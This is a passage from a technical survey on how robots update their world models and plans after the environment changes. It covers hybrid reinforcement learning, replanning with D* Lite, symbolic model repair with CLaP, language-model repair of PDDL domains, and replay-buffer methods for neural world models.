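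Even in the one-box warehouse, finding the changed state-action pairs takes far more samples than relearning them. Oil that cuts the gripper's success rate from 90% to 10% changes 20 pairs, which would take 16 million samples to relearn. Finding them would take at least 2.3 billion, because the method checks every drive between every two shelves as carefully as it checks the gripper. It also allows for each action leading to any of the 420 states, although a lift has only two possible outcomes. A symbolic model specifies which actions to check closely and which outcomes each can have, which is a large part of its appeal for repair.

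### The grid-world experiment

Qu and colleagues tested HySRL on a grid of this size, a 4 × 4 room with four moves and 20 steps per episode. Each move went in the intended direction 95% of the time. After the change, three cells became traps that the agent could not leave, so 12 cell-move pairs changed. HySRL had a record of 100,000 episodes from the room without traps. They compared it with BPI-UCBVI, a leading method that learns only from new data.

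HySRL found the optimal policy after about one million samples, and BPI-UCBVI converged more slowly. Qu and colleagues set β to 0.45 and σ to 0.25, so σβ is about 0.11. For those values, the formulas give 42 million samples for updating and 51 million for starting over. HySRL needed far fewer, and its old record contained only two million steps, so the formulas are a poor guide to the absolute number of samples needed in a world this simple.

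The experiment is also a weak test of the guarantee, because the proof does not cover the exploration bonuses used in it. Both methods decide where to explore using bonuses that reflect uncertainty. Qu and colleagues multiplied the theoretical bonuses by 0.002, and those in HySRL's first stage by one millionth. This is common practice, because the theoretical values are so high that any method would explore for far too long.

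A second experiment tested HySRL with a wrong β. The assumed minimum shift stayed at 0.45, but the success rate of moves fell from 95% to between 90% and 55%, a shift of only 0.05 to 0.4. The resulting policies were only slightly worse and still better than BPI-UCBVI's after the same number of samples. This is encouraging because β will rarely be known exactly. When HySRL misses a shift, it keeps planning with the old probabilities, and in this room slightly wrong slip rates probably do not change the best route much.

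### Shifts of any size

The separability assumption excludes wear, and the assumption that the robot can reach every changed pair may be unrealistic in a large or dangerous environment. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions, but the robot then needs an upper limit ν for each pair on how far its distribution may have moved. This distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance.

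For each action, their method computes two optimistic estimates of value, one from new data alone and one from old and new data pooled. The pooled estimate includes an added allowance for the shift, equal to Hν times the share of old data in the pool. The method uses the lower estimate. If ν is large, the allowance makes the pooled estimate high, and the old data have no effect. The pooled estimate is more precise when ν is small, so the robot can stop exploring poor actions sooner.

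The saving is guaranteed only for very small shifts. Ignoring constants, old data for a pair help only if H³ν is less than Δ, the reward the robot loses by choosing that action instead of the best one. With H = 20 and Δ = 1, ν must be below 1/8,000. Wu and colleagues note that a finer analysis could reduce the dependence on H.

ν can also differ between pairs, which is more useful for a robot. If the robot knows that spilled oil reached only the gripper, it can set ν to zero for driving and reuse all its data on 7,980 of the 8,820 pairs without testing any of them. Wu and colleagues cite a result for bandits, the one-step case of an MDP, that no method can be guaranteed to beat learning from new data alone unless it has prior information about the shift. They also describe a version that tries several guesses at the size of the shift and favours those that work best, but by the same argument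 it cannot be guaranteed to save anything.

### Correcting the plan

Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, ask how much computation it takes to update a plan when the robot knows exactly what has changed and needs no more samples. They consider the smallest possible change, which moves some probability from one next state to another for a single state-action pair. The algorithm only has to keep track of one number, the best expected reward from the starting state.

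In the worst case, each change takes time nearly proportional to SAH, averaged over a long series of changes, which is close to the time needed to go through every state, action and step again. Approximation doesn't help, because the bound applies even to an algorithm that only has to distinguish a value of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100.

The result depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about satisfiability. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables meets a list of conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that no algorithm is substantially faster once each condition may involve enough variables. This is a stronger assumption than the conjecture that P ≠ NP. That conjecture could not by itself establish a bound like this one, because recomputing a plan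 already takes only polynomial time.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from a problem about two collections of n sets, X₁ to Xₙ and Y₁ to Yₙ, all drawn from a small pool of elements. Either some X contains all of some Y, or every X contains only a tiny fraction of every Y. Under the hypothesis, determining which is true takes time nearly proportional to n², about as long as comparing every X with every Y.

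Papadimitriou and Peng turn this into a changing MDP. The agent chooses one of the X sets and moves to a random element of it, which leads to a reward if it belongs to the current Y set. For example, let X₁ = {1, 2, 3}, X₂ = {2, 4, 5} and Y = {2, 4}. Choosing X₁ earns the reward with probability 1/3, and choosing X₂ with probability 2/3, so the best value is 2/3. This equals the size of Y divided by the size of an X set, a value the agent can reach only if some X set contains all of Y.

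The proof then replaces Y with the next set by redirecting the transitions of individual elements, which takes few changes because the pool is small. After each replacement, the best value shows whether any X contains the new Y. One pass through all the Y sets therefore settles all n² comparisons with slightly more than n changes. If an algorithm could update the value in far fewer than n steps per change, it would solve the set problem much faster than the hypothesis allows. The MDP has about n states, so the time per change must be nearly proportional to the number of states.

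Two refinements complete the argument. If the X sets are L times as large as the Y sets, even full containment gives a success probability of only 1/L, so the proof gives the agent L attempts. The probability of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − 1/L)ᴸ

which is always above 63%, while it stays close to zero if every overlap is tiny. Papadimitriou and Peng also spread the X sets over different states, actions and steps, which raises the bound from S to SAH.

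### Adding an action is easier

If the only changes are new actions, the update time no longer depends on the number of states. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm that keeps the value accurate to within ε in time on the order of H⁵/ε³ per new action. A new action cannot make the best plan worse, so values only rise. The algorithm passes an increase on to earlier states only once it exceeds ε/(4H). Since no value can exceed H, each value can trigger at most 4H²/ε of these updates.

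This helps only when the state space is enormous. With H = 20 and ε = 0.1, H⁵/ε³ is 3.2 billion, while SAH in the one-box warehouse is 176,400. The advantage also disappears if the value has to be almost exact, because the time per insertion then grows nearly in proportion to the number of insertions.

Removing the pallet from aisle 7 opens a route without closing any others, so updating the plan takes less computation than it would after a change that blocks a route.

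Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem takes the new model as given and concerns only the computation that follows. They suggest that it favours restarting over updating, and they mention methods that restart the whole learning process after enough change. The theorem is a reason to recompute the plan from scratch, but not to discard data. For example, it is no reason for a robot to relearn how its wheels work when its gripper becomes oily.

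### Path planners that reuse earlier searches

Mobile robots have reused plans successfully for decades. The best-known methods are D* and its simpler successor D* Lite, which find shortest routes on a map as the robot discovers obstacles. Koenig and Likhachev (2005), in *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, give an example in which a newly found obstacle changes the distance to the goal for only about 15% of locations. Most of these locations are far from the robot's route, so their distances do not matter for the new plan.

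For each location, D* Lite stores its current estimate of the distance to the goal and a second estimate calculated from the location's neighbours. The second estimate is the lowest sum of the distance to a neighbour and that neighbour's current estimate. When the two are equal, the location needs no work. When a passage becomes blocked, they differ at the locations next to it, and D* Lite puts these locations in a queue. It corrects them in order, starting with the one that could give the shortest route, and adds any neighbours that the correction affects. It stops when no location left in the queue could improve the robot's route.

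Koenig and Likhachev compared D* Lite with other methods on grids of 129 × 129 cells and averaged the results over 500 runs. In one set of grids, randomly placed obstacles blocked 40% of cells. In the other, all cells were passable but some were slower to cross. The comparison included a version of A*, the standard search method that uses estimated distances to focus on promising routes, which starts from scratch every time.

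| Method | Reuses earlier searches | Focuses on promising routes | Planning time, random obstacles (ms) | Planning time, varied terrain (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | No | No | 302.3 | 194.1 |
| A* | No | Yes | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| DynamicSWSF-FP | Yes | No | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| D* Lite | Yes | Yes | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Focusing the search accounts for most of the improvement. A* is about 40 times as fast as breadth-first search in both settings, and reuse makes D* Lite 2.6 to 4.9 times as fast as A*. The comparison somewhat favours D* Lite because A* replanned whenever the robot saw an obstacle. In a later comment, Koenig and Likhachev note that D* Lite loses its advantage on small grids if A* replans only when an obstacle blocks the current route.

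Prioritized sweeping applies a similar idea when actions have uncertain outcomes. It starts from the state where the model changed and works backwards to the states that lead there, beginning with those that matter most. As *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?* (2017) explains, a change in an action's value affects earlier states only if that action was the best one before the change or is the best one after it. If the robot already fetches a person for every lift, a fall in the gripper's success rate from 20% to 10% changes no other value, so the update ends immediately.

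### Why these results do not conflict

The lower bound is for a worst-case series of changes, while the D* Lite experiments use changes that a moving robot typically meets. In the worst-case construction, the repeated changes occur at the last step before the reward, where they can alter the value of every earlier choice. D* Lite searches backwards from the goal, and the robot's sensors detect obstacles close to the robot, so most of the stored distances, which concern the area between the obstacle and the goal, stay correct.

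D* Lite loses much of its advantage over starting from scratch when a change happens near the goal. *Static and Dynamic Path Planning Using Incremental Heuristic Search* (2018) reports that these repairs take more computation, and that systems often abandon a repair and plan from scratch after a large change or when a time limit expires. In the warehouse, a pallet beside the robot affects a few routes, while a pallet in front of the loading bay can change the distance to the bay from every shelf.

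In the worst case, D* Lite is no more efficient than starting over with A*, because it may process each location twice in one repair, whereas A* processes each at most once. For planning with symbolic actions, Nebel and Koehler's *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* likewise found that reusing an old plan is not provably more efficient in the worst case.

Starting over can also work better than updating in ordinary cases if the planner is fast enough. *Revisiting Replanning from Scratch* (Sabbadini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves and has a tenth of a second to make each new plan. In 50 attempts in one environment, EIT*, which started afresh every time, always reached the goal. RRTˣ, which repairs its earlier search, never did, because updating its large network of possible paths took too long. Comparisons also often leave out the work of finding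 which stored paths the new obstacles block. If the map does not supply this information, a planner that reuses paths must check them one by one.

### Choosing when to update

On some robots, sensing and computing draw on the same battery. *When Should a Robot Replan?* (Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that may update only a fixed number of times during a mission. In each update, the robot observes a transition, re-estimates the model and computes a new policy. Between updates, it follows its latest policy and uses the model to predict where it is.

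One rule for timing updates comes from a bound on dynamic regret that grows with the drift since the last update. The robot updates when a score based on the expected loss passes a threshold, or when it has waited longer than it would if its remaining updates were evenly spaced. This rule did better than other schedules with the same budget for a simulated Mars rover with changing wheel slip and for a small quadrotor flying among obstacles. It requires a known limit on how fast the dynamics drift, so it suits gradual wear better than sudden changes such as a spill.

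The rule counts the whole update as one unit, so a robot cannot collect new data without also replanning, or replan without collecting new data. The warehouse robot would do better to separate the two, because it can replan in a fraction of a second whenever a new delivery comes in, but collecting new data about its gripper takes ten seconds per lift.

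## Repairing the changed parts of a symbolic model

A robot can avoid many trial actions if it knows which entry of its model failed and collects new data only about that entry. Karia and colleagues built an algorithm for this, CLaP (Continual Learning and Planning), which compares every outcome with a symbolic model and relearns only the parts that observations contradict.

### One repair, step by step

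CLaP plans with its current model, takes the first action of the plan and checks the outcome. If the model allows that outcome, CLaP adds it to a count and carries on. Otherwise it marks the precondition or effect that the outcome contradicts, runs a test to find out what is true now, corrects the model and plans again.

Suppose the warehouse robot takes a box from the high shelf and tries to drive away with its platform still raised, as it always has done before. New safety software blocks driving while the platform is up, so the robot doesn't move. In the model, driving always gets the robot to the new location, so a single failed drive contradicts the model.

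At least three repairs to the model would explain the failure. Driving may now require a lowered platform, or it may require an empty gripper, since the gripper was full when the robot tried to drive. The wheels may instead have stopped working altogether.

There are generally far too many possible repairs to try them all. An action's precondition can require a fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. Each of the action's effects can likewise make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. The pick-up action involves four facts and has two effects, so it has 12 of these three-way choices. That gives 3¹², or about 531,000, possible versions of this action alone.

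CLaP therefore settles one fact at a time. It takes two candidate models that differ in a single fact and looks for a policy that would lead to different results under each. Finding this policy is a planning problem, so the robot takes no steps in the environment during the search. The problem contains two copies of every fact, one for each candidate, and the solver stops when it reaches a state where the two copies of a fact differ.

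A good test for the blocked drive is to lower the platform while still holding the box, then try to drive. If the robot moves, the wheels work and holding the box doesn't prevent driving, so the raised platform must have been the cause. CLaP leaves the model of lifting unchanged and adds one precondition to the driving entry, that the platform is lowered. The next plan then includes a step to lower it.

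CLaP runs each test policy a fixed number of times, 100 in the main experiments, so it can also estimate probabilities. If a new contradiction appears during these runs, CLaP adds it to the list of things to resolve. The method it builds on could not do this because it assumed the world stays fixed while the robot learns.

CLaP looks for unknown changes only when its model contains no path to the goal or after more than ten failed attempts. It then takes random walks of up to 40 steps to find an outcome that contradicts the model. If someone removed a pallet from aisle 7, the robot would not start this search, because it would still reach its goal by the longer route.

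### Testing for changed probabilities

A gripper that slips more often than before produces no outcome that the model rules out, so CLaP also compares how often each outcome occurs with how often it should. It uses Pearson's chi-square test:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − N pᵢ)² / (N pᵢ)

Here N is the number of attempts, Oᵢ is the number of times outcome i occurred, and pᵢ is its probability in the model. If the modelled slip rate is 10%, 101 lifts should include about ten slips. If there are 20 slips, χ² is about 10.8.

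Whether 10.8 is surprising depends on the degrees of freedom, which is the number of counts that can vary independently. Once the total is fixed, the last count follows from the others, so the standard value is the number of outcomes minus one, which is one for the gripper. Karia and colleagues instead state that they use zero degrees of freedom. Taken literally, this would make the test fail whenever the counts differ at all from the prediction, because a chi-square variable with zero degrees of freedom is always zero.

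The explanation may be a software setting. The chi-square function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, has an adjustment called "delta degrees of freedom". It defaults to zero, which gives the standard number of degrees of freedom. With one degree of freedom and the paper's 5% threshold, χ² must exceed 3.84, which for 101 lifts requires at least 17 slips or at most four.

CLaP runs the test only after it has counted more than 100 outcomes of an action, whereas CUSUM needed about five attempts to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 20%. In the two-lever experiment, CLaP reached the goal about 1,550 times, compared with 950 for a learner without the test and an expected 1,700 for instant switching. The wait explains roughly half of CLaP's shortfall from 1,700, because pulling the wrong lever 101 times loses about 80 goals. The experiment can't show which degrees of freedom the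 program used, because a fall from 80% to 10% fails the test either way.

The probabilities in this experiment also happened to favor CLaP. After the test failed, its estimate of how often the first lever worked dropped to about 10%. This was below its outdated estimate of 20% for the second lever, so the planner switched, which revealed that the second lever now worked 90% of the time. If the estimate for the first lever had fallen only to 30%, the planner would probably have kept using that lever.

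CLaP repeats its test after every outcome, so a 5% threshold will produce frequent false alarms. These do little harm because CLaP responds to a failed test by replacing the old probabilities with the recorded frequencies, which takes no extra trials.

Changes during a task are a bigger concern. The counts start from zero when CLaP learns an entry or receives a new task, but the published steps do not include clearing them after a failed test. Suppose oil cuts the gripper's success rate from 90% to 20% after 1,000 lifts in the same task. The test fails about 27 lifts later, but the recorded success rate is still 88%. The recorded rate would take around 13,000 more lifts to fall below 25%, the point at which fetching a person is quicker. Clearing the counts after each failed test would avoid this, and the program may well do so, since the paper describes the test as a way to restart the estimate.

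### What the theorem covers

Karia and colleagues prove that CLaP's learning is "locally convergent" in each period between changes. This means that for any error smaller than the model's current error, there is a finite set of transitions such that learning from any data that include them would bring the model's error down to that level.

Their measure of error ignores probabilities, so the theorem covers the blocked drive but not the slippery gripper. The theorem also puts no limit on the number of steps needed to collect the right transitions, so CLaP might not finish before the next change. It doesn't cover how many tasks the robot completes in the meantime.

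The published proof is only a sketch, and its first step assumes that everything the current model allows can really happen. This assumption is reasonable for a model that CLaP has learned correctly since the last change, but it fails for a stale model, which may still allow the robot to drive with its platform raised. A full proof would have to show that CLaP removes outdated entries as well as adding missing ones.

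Some outdated entries are hard to remove by looking for contradictions. If the gripper breaks completely, every lift fails, but each failure matches the listed outcome "nothing changes". The model still lists success as a possible outcome, and only the chi-square test can detect the error.

### The experiments

Karia and colleagues tested CLaP in four simulated planning domains from international competitions. In each domain, the agent had 100,000 steps for each of five tasks, and they averaged the results over ten runs. For each new task, they picked one action at random and added, deleted or altered up to three facts in its preconditions and up to three in its effects. The changes accumulated, so by the last task several actions differed from the original domain.

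The experiments compared CLaP with Q-learning, the fully informed Oracle and Adaptive QACE. Adaptive QACE also learns a symbolic model by running test policies, but it relearns every action from scratch after any contradiction.

| Domain | Task | Types of fact | Actions | CLaP compared with Adaptive QACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld | Drive to a destination despite random flat tyres | 4 | 2 | Little difference |
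| Blocksworld | Stack blocks that sometimes fall | 5 | 4 | Completed more tasks |
| Elevators | Collect coins in a building with shafts and gates | 9 | 10 | Completed more tasks; Adaptive QACE did worse than Q-learning |
| FirstResponders | Put out fires and treat victims | 13 | 10 | Completed more tasks |

CLaP's average rewards were very close to the Oracle's, and it generally recovered from changes in fewer steps than the other learners. Its advantage over rebuilding the model was smallest in Tireworld, which has only two actions to relearn. In FirstResponders, Adaptive QACE had to relearn ten actions after every contradiction, although only one had changed. Karia and colleagues leave open how a robot could predict which approach will take fewer steps. The theoretical break-even point for updating is little help because it treats every state-action pair separately, while a symbolic entry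 covers many.

In Elevators, Adaptive QACE used its whole budget on actions that the task didn't need. This could be because it relearned the whole model, because it had to finish doing so before returning to the task, or both. A learner that rebuilt its model but stopped as soon as it could reach the goal might have done much better. The experiments didn't include one, so we can't tell how much of CLaP's advantage comes from repairing less and how much from stopping earlier.

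The changes were also close to ideal for repair. Only one action changed at a time, and the simulators ran on files in the same kind of language as CLaP's model, so CLaP could express every change exactly. A heavy new payload might alter most of a robot's actions at once, leaving much less of the old model to reuse.

### Choosing between repairs

Automated planning researchers also study model repair without a robot, to correct handwritten models. The main overview is *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* by Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025). According to *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* by Hwang and Won (2026), the survey groups methods by what the repaired model must achieve, such as making a task solvable or allowing some plans and excluding others. The survey also discusses which of the possible repaired models to aim for.

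Suppose a model's pick-up action lacks the effect "the robot holds the box". An ordinary delivery then looks impossible, because putting a box down requires the robot to hold it. Adding the missing effect fixes this with a single edit. So does deleting that requirement from the put-down action, but the robot could then plan to put down boxes it has never lifted. One record of a failed put-down with an empty gripper would rule out the second repair.

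A finite list of good and bad plans cannot express a rule such as "never drive with the platform raised", which excludes infinitely many plans. In *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, Sheng and Bercher write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.

Repair methods edit or remove existing actions but do not create new ones, according to *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026). If the warehouse installs a conveyor belt, the robot needs a new action, which it cannot get by correcting its existing actions for driving and lifting. Pozanco and colleagues also found that most methods cannot compare the benefits of different possible changes.

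### Acting before the right repair is known

CLaP keeps testing until it has resolved a contradiction, whereas Hwang and Won studied a controller that can act while several repairs are still possible. They simulated 24 devices with two stages each. A hidden rule determined which of 16 possible settings each stage accepted. The controller started with a wrong rule for each stage and saw six outcomes from it. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then proposed a corrected rule for each of the 48 stages. Every proposal fitted its stage's six outcomes, but only 16 of the 48 were fully correct.

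For each job, the controller could try one setting in stage A and another in stage B, or pay 8 for a backup that always works. The expected cost of trying the two settings is

L = c_A + p_A c_B + 8 (1 − p_A p_B)

where c_A and c_B are the costs of the two attempts. The probability p_A is the total weight of the remaining candidate rules under which stage A accepts its setting, and p_B is the same for stage B. A controller that trusts a single repair sets both probabilities to 0 or 1.

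Over 1,536 separate jobs, a controller that relied only on the language model's repairs had a total cost of 9,227. A mixed belief, which gave half the weight to the proposed repair and spread the other half over all compatible rules, reduced this by 2.1% to 9,030. Giving every compatible rule the same weight resulted in a total of 9,264. Compared with the single repair, the mixed belief had a lower cost on eight devices, a higher cost on nine and the same cost on seven, so the overall reduction came from a few devices with large differences.

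The controller could also test a setting before choosing. In one recorded job, the best option before any test was the backup, with an expected cost of 8. The controller estimated a 27.8% probability that stage B would accept a certain setting, which would lower the expected cost to 3.41. The expected saving from testing was therefore 0.278 × (8 − 3.41), or about 1.28, which was more than the test's cost of 1. Stage B accepted the setting, and the job cost 4.25 in total.

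A test is useful only if its result could change which choice is best, and even then it may add more to the total than it saves. For the controller with the mixed belief, testing reduced the total by 7.8% when each test added 0.25 and by 0.1% when each added 1. When each test would have added 4, the controller ran none. Once the added amount also included resetting the device and getting through stage A, tests no longer saved anything on separate jobs. The warehouse robot has a similar overhead if it has to drive to the high shelf before it can test its platform.

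Hwang and Won then gave each device 64 jobs in a row and let the controller learn from ordinary work. Up to four tests per device now reduced the cost of the mixed belief by 5.1%, to 8,069, but equal weights without tests had a lower cost of 7,960. Without tests, the controller with the mixed belief chose the backup 741 times, compared with 571 for equal weights, so it saw fewer outcomes. It disproved 16 of the language model's 32 wrong rules, while the controller with equal weights disproved 30. The counts do not prove that learning less caused the higher cost. A robot that stops using its gripper has the same problem, because it never discovers that someone has cleaned it.

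The devices were much simpler than a warehouse. Their rules never changed or produced random outcomes, and the controller could list every possible repair. The margin between equal weights and the mixed belief with tests was also too small to be reliable with only 24 devices.

### Repair by language models

In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) asked language models to correct 12 planning models that contained randomly inserted errors. They compared the results with a symbolic method that finds the smallest set of edits that makes a planning model pass every test. Each test is either a plan that must work or one that must fail at a given action. The symbolic method chooses arbitrarily between equally small sets of edits, and the true correction may require more edits than the smallest set.

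They compared each repair with the true correction using an F1 score, which combines the share of proposed edits that were right with the share of true edits that the repair included. The symbolic method scored 0.49 and the best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87. Language models improved quickly. With default settings and without the test plans, the best model from 2025 scored 0.53 and the best from 2026 scored 0.85.

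But the language models' repairs often failed tests. GLM 5.2's best repairs passed 82% of tests on average, and only 6% in one domain. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest average, 92%. The symbolic method passes every test by design. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher therefore recommend having a language model rank the likely repairs and a symbolic program check them. They note that the benchmark domains may have been in the models' training data.

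These results may not carry over to a robot with a stale model. GLM 5.2 achieved its best score without seeing any test plans, by inferring from names such as "pick-up" what each action should do. But a stale model looks correct, because it accurately describes how the warehouse used to work. A language model that sees only the model file would receive the same text before and after the change.

The names can even mislead, because their obvious meaning may be outdated after a change in the warehouse. The word "drive", for example, doesn't suggest that the platform must be down. In the benchmark, by contrast, the errors made the models less sensible, and the repair restored the obvious meaning. The robot would have to supply its record of failed actions, but in this study, adding test plans lowered GLM 5.2's default score from 0.85 to 0.78, possibly because long plans are hard to reason about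 together and fill the language model's working context.

### Other agents for unexpected change

RAPid-Learn and HYDRA, two earlier agents for worlds that change without warning, differ from CLaP mainly in what they adjust.

| Agent | What starts the adaptation | What it adjusts | Outcome probabilities in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLaP | An outcome that the model rules out, or shifted frequencies | Preconditions, effects and probabilities | Yes |
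| RAPid-Learn | An action that doesn't have its listed effects | A learned policy that takes over when the action fails | No |
| HYDRA | Behaviour that departs from expectations | Elements of the model, including physical quantities | No |

*RAPid-Learn*, by Goel, Shukla and colleagues, leaves the failed entry unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to find a way around the failure. The agent gets a large reward for reaching any state from which it can continue the rest of its plan. It explores new objects and actions first, assuming that they caused the failure.

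RAPid-Learn was tested in a grid world modelled on Minecraft, where the agent crafts a pogo stick. In one test, a new kind of tree gave rubber only if the agent stood one block away and placed a tap in front of it. The agent's vocabulary had no term for "one block away", so no edit to its symbolic model could have described the solution. RAPid-Learn found a solution after about 28,500 steps, while two methods that transferred a previously learned policy never succeeded. In another test, the agent needed an axe to break trees. RAPid-Learn adapted within about 1,300 to 2,350 steps, depending on how it explored, while the transfer methods took 98,000 and 557,000.

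The disadvantage is that the planner doesn't learn from the fix. Whenever a plan includes the failed action, the agent tries it again before using the learned policy, and the planner can't account for the extra steps. Goel and colleagues leave it to future work to turn the learned policy into a symbolic action. *NovelGym* (2024) describes an earlier system, SPOTTER, that does learn new symbolic actions through reinforcement learning, but Goel and colleagues object that it assumes a fixed starting arrangement and needs a custom planner. RAPid-Learn would also have little to guide its exploration if the gripper were worn, because wear doesn't add any new object or action to the scene.

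Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) introduced HYDRA, an agent that plans with continuous quantities, in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*. In a version of the game Angry Birds, for instance, its model includes the strength of gravity and the damage a bird does to a block. When results differ from expectations, HYDRA searches through possible changes to the model. In a related short paper, *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023) report that the approach handles a class of changes very quickly and that people can read the resulting repairs.

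HYDRA's language would suit a robot whose braking distance grows under a heavy load, a relationship that CLaP's true-or-false facts describe poorly. But HYDRA's models are deterministic. When chopping down a tree yields a random amount of wood, the model assumes the best case, and HYDRA replans if it gets less. With the gripper, HYDRA would plan as if every lift succeeds, so it could not calculate when fetching a person becomes quicker than using the gripper.

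In both the RAPid-Learn and CLaP experiments, the researchers chose the changes themselves. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Soni and colleagues, 2023) reports a harder test, in which a third party evaluated a logic-based agent in the board game Monopoly, with changes to the rules and to the agent's possible actions. The agent detected and adapted to many kinds of change at high rates. This is better evidence that symbolic methods can cope with surprises, but a board game doesn't test how they handle worn parts or faulty sensors.

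### Assumptions behind the repair

CLaP can repair a model using only the facts already in that model. Suppose half of all boxes are now too heavy for the gripper, but no fact records a box's weight. The robot retries each heavy box until time runs out, because every failure matches the outcome "nothing changes". Random walks don't help, because they search for outcomes that the model rules out. The failures soon lower the recorded success rate to far below 25%, and the robot then fetches a person for every box, including the light ones it could lift. With a fact for "heavy", CLaP could describe the change with one precondition.

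CLaP also assumes that the robot always sees the true state. It starts a repair after a single contradiction, so one wrong sensor reading can trigger a needless repair. Suppose one step in 1,000 produces a false contradiction, and each leads to a four-step test that runs 100 times. In a task of 100,000 steps, these tests would take up about 40,000 steps. The agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) adapts only after outcomes violate the same rule twice in a row. If sensor errors are independent, requiring two violations would make needless repairs about a thousand times rarer, and the robot would need only one more attempt to notice a real change in how it drives.

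The experiments relied on a simulator that restored the starting state after every attempt. Some tests are easy to repeat without these resets. The robot can lower its platform, drive to another location and back, and raise the platform again 100 times in a little over an hour, and one or two runs would be enough to identify the safety lock. Other tests have effects that the robot can't undo, such as breaking a glass box. The changes in the block-stacking experiment often created dead ends, from which the agent could no longer reach its goal, but each reset let it try again. Karia and colleagues also wanted to use a version in which stacking can destroy the table, but they could not generate suitable tasks.

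The modelling language also limits which changes CLaP can express. In CLaP's models, only the robot's actions change anything, and an action can affect only the objects it names. If someone removes a box while the robot is driving towards it, the outcome contradicts the model's entry for driving. No edit to that entry can account for the missing box, because the driving action names only the robot and two locations. HYDRA's language includes events that happen independently of the agent, but its designers still have to anticipate which quantities and events the model will need.

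## Updating a neural world model

When new safety software stops the warehouse robot from driving with its platform raised, a symbolic model needs one new precondition for driving, and its entry for lifting stays the same. A neural world model has no separate entry for driving. Its predictions share many of the same weights, so training that corrects one prediction can alter others. The robot controls what the network learns mainly through its replay buffer, the store of past transitions the network trains on.

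### Interference and forgetting

Suppose the buffer holds 900 stops on a dry floor, each 50 cm long. Someone then polishes the floor, and the next 100 stops take 100 cm each. The camera images and commands are the same on both floors, so a network that minimises squared error over all 1,000 stops predicts the average, 55 cm. The prediction stays more than 5 cm too short until the robot has made 8,100 stops on the polished floor.

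Deleting the old data solves this problem but can cause catastrophic forgetting. If the robot then spends a day driving up and down one aisle, the buffer has no record of lifts or the other aisles, and further training can overwrite what the network learned about them.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the interference-forgetting dilemma, in which old data in the replay buffer interferes with learning about a change, but discarding that data makes the model forget what is still true. In one experiment, DreamerV2 controlled a simulated arm that could reach for either of two targets. After training, the reward at the first target fell from 4 to 1, while the reward at the second stayed at 2. The arm then practised only near the first target. With a large buffer, the model's estimate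 for the first target ended up at about 2.5, so the model still ranked it above the second. With a small buffer, the estimate fell correctly to about 1, but the model forgot the reward at the second target.

A network's design can limit how far an error spreads. Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025), in *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, trained a network that estimates which inputs influence each predicted variable and masks the rest. They then changed how strongly a simulated wheeled robot responded to commands. Prediction error rose by 0.010 when the change affected turning, which influences only the predicted heading, and by 0.016 when it affected forward speed, which influences both position coordinates. The other networks they tested made larger errors. However, the masks only separate variables, so the network still uses the same weights for polished and unpolished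 aisles.

Most methods instead change the training data, or replace all or part of the network.

| Response to a change | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Continue training on all data | Old data hold back the correction |
| Discard all old data | The network can forget what is still true |
| Reset the dynamics network | Predictions are poor until it has relearned |
| Keep a library of models | Each new condition needs another model |
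| Discard old data only near the change | The robot needs a way to judge what is near |

### Local forgetting

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues proposed the last of these. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest transition when it is full, but theirs deletes the oldest transition in the new one's neighbourhood once that neighbourhood holds a set number of transitions. To define neighbourhoods, they first train a separate network that gives similar codes to states one action apart. A stored transition is in the new one's neighbourhood if the codes of their starting states are within a set distance.

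The buffer therefore discards old data only where the robot is collecting new data. With this buffer, DreamerV2 learned the new reward at the first target without forgetting the reward at the second. In another test, in which an underpowered car had to climb a hill, the method needed about 30,000 stored transitions to adapt, while an ordinary buffer failed even with 4.5 million.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed only rewards, not the effects of actions. They point out that a change in dynamics can also change which states are close together. For example, if a pallet blocks an aisle, locations on either side of it are no longer one action apart, so the robot would have to relearn its neighbourhoods as well.

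Local deletion also works poorly for faults in the robot's own body. Oil on the gripper affects lifts at all 20 locations, but local deletion would remove outdated lift records only at the locations the robot revisits. Because a neighbourhood depends on the state and not on the action, repeated drives past a shelf could also push out accurate records of lifts there.

### Discarding all old data

Yang tested a blunter approach called CAWM (Changepoint-Aware World Models), which deletes nearly all old data after an alarm but keeps the network. It runs on DreamerV3 and monitors the dynamics loss, which measures how far the latent state predicted from history is from the one the network infers once it has the new observation. A CUSUM test adds up unusually high losses:

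Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the loss exceeds its recent average, and the alarm sounds when S passes 8. If the loss stays 1.5 standard deviations above average, S rises by 1 per reading and passes 8 at the ninth reading. CAWM takes a reading every 100 frames of simulation, so the alarm takes 900 frames to sound. Yang also tried measuring surprise on only the newest transitions, but found that signal too weak and noisy.

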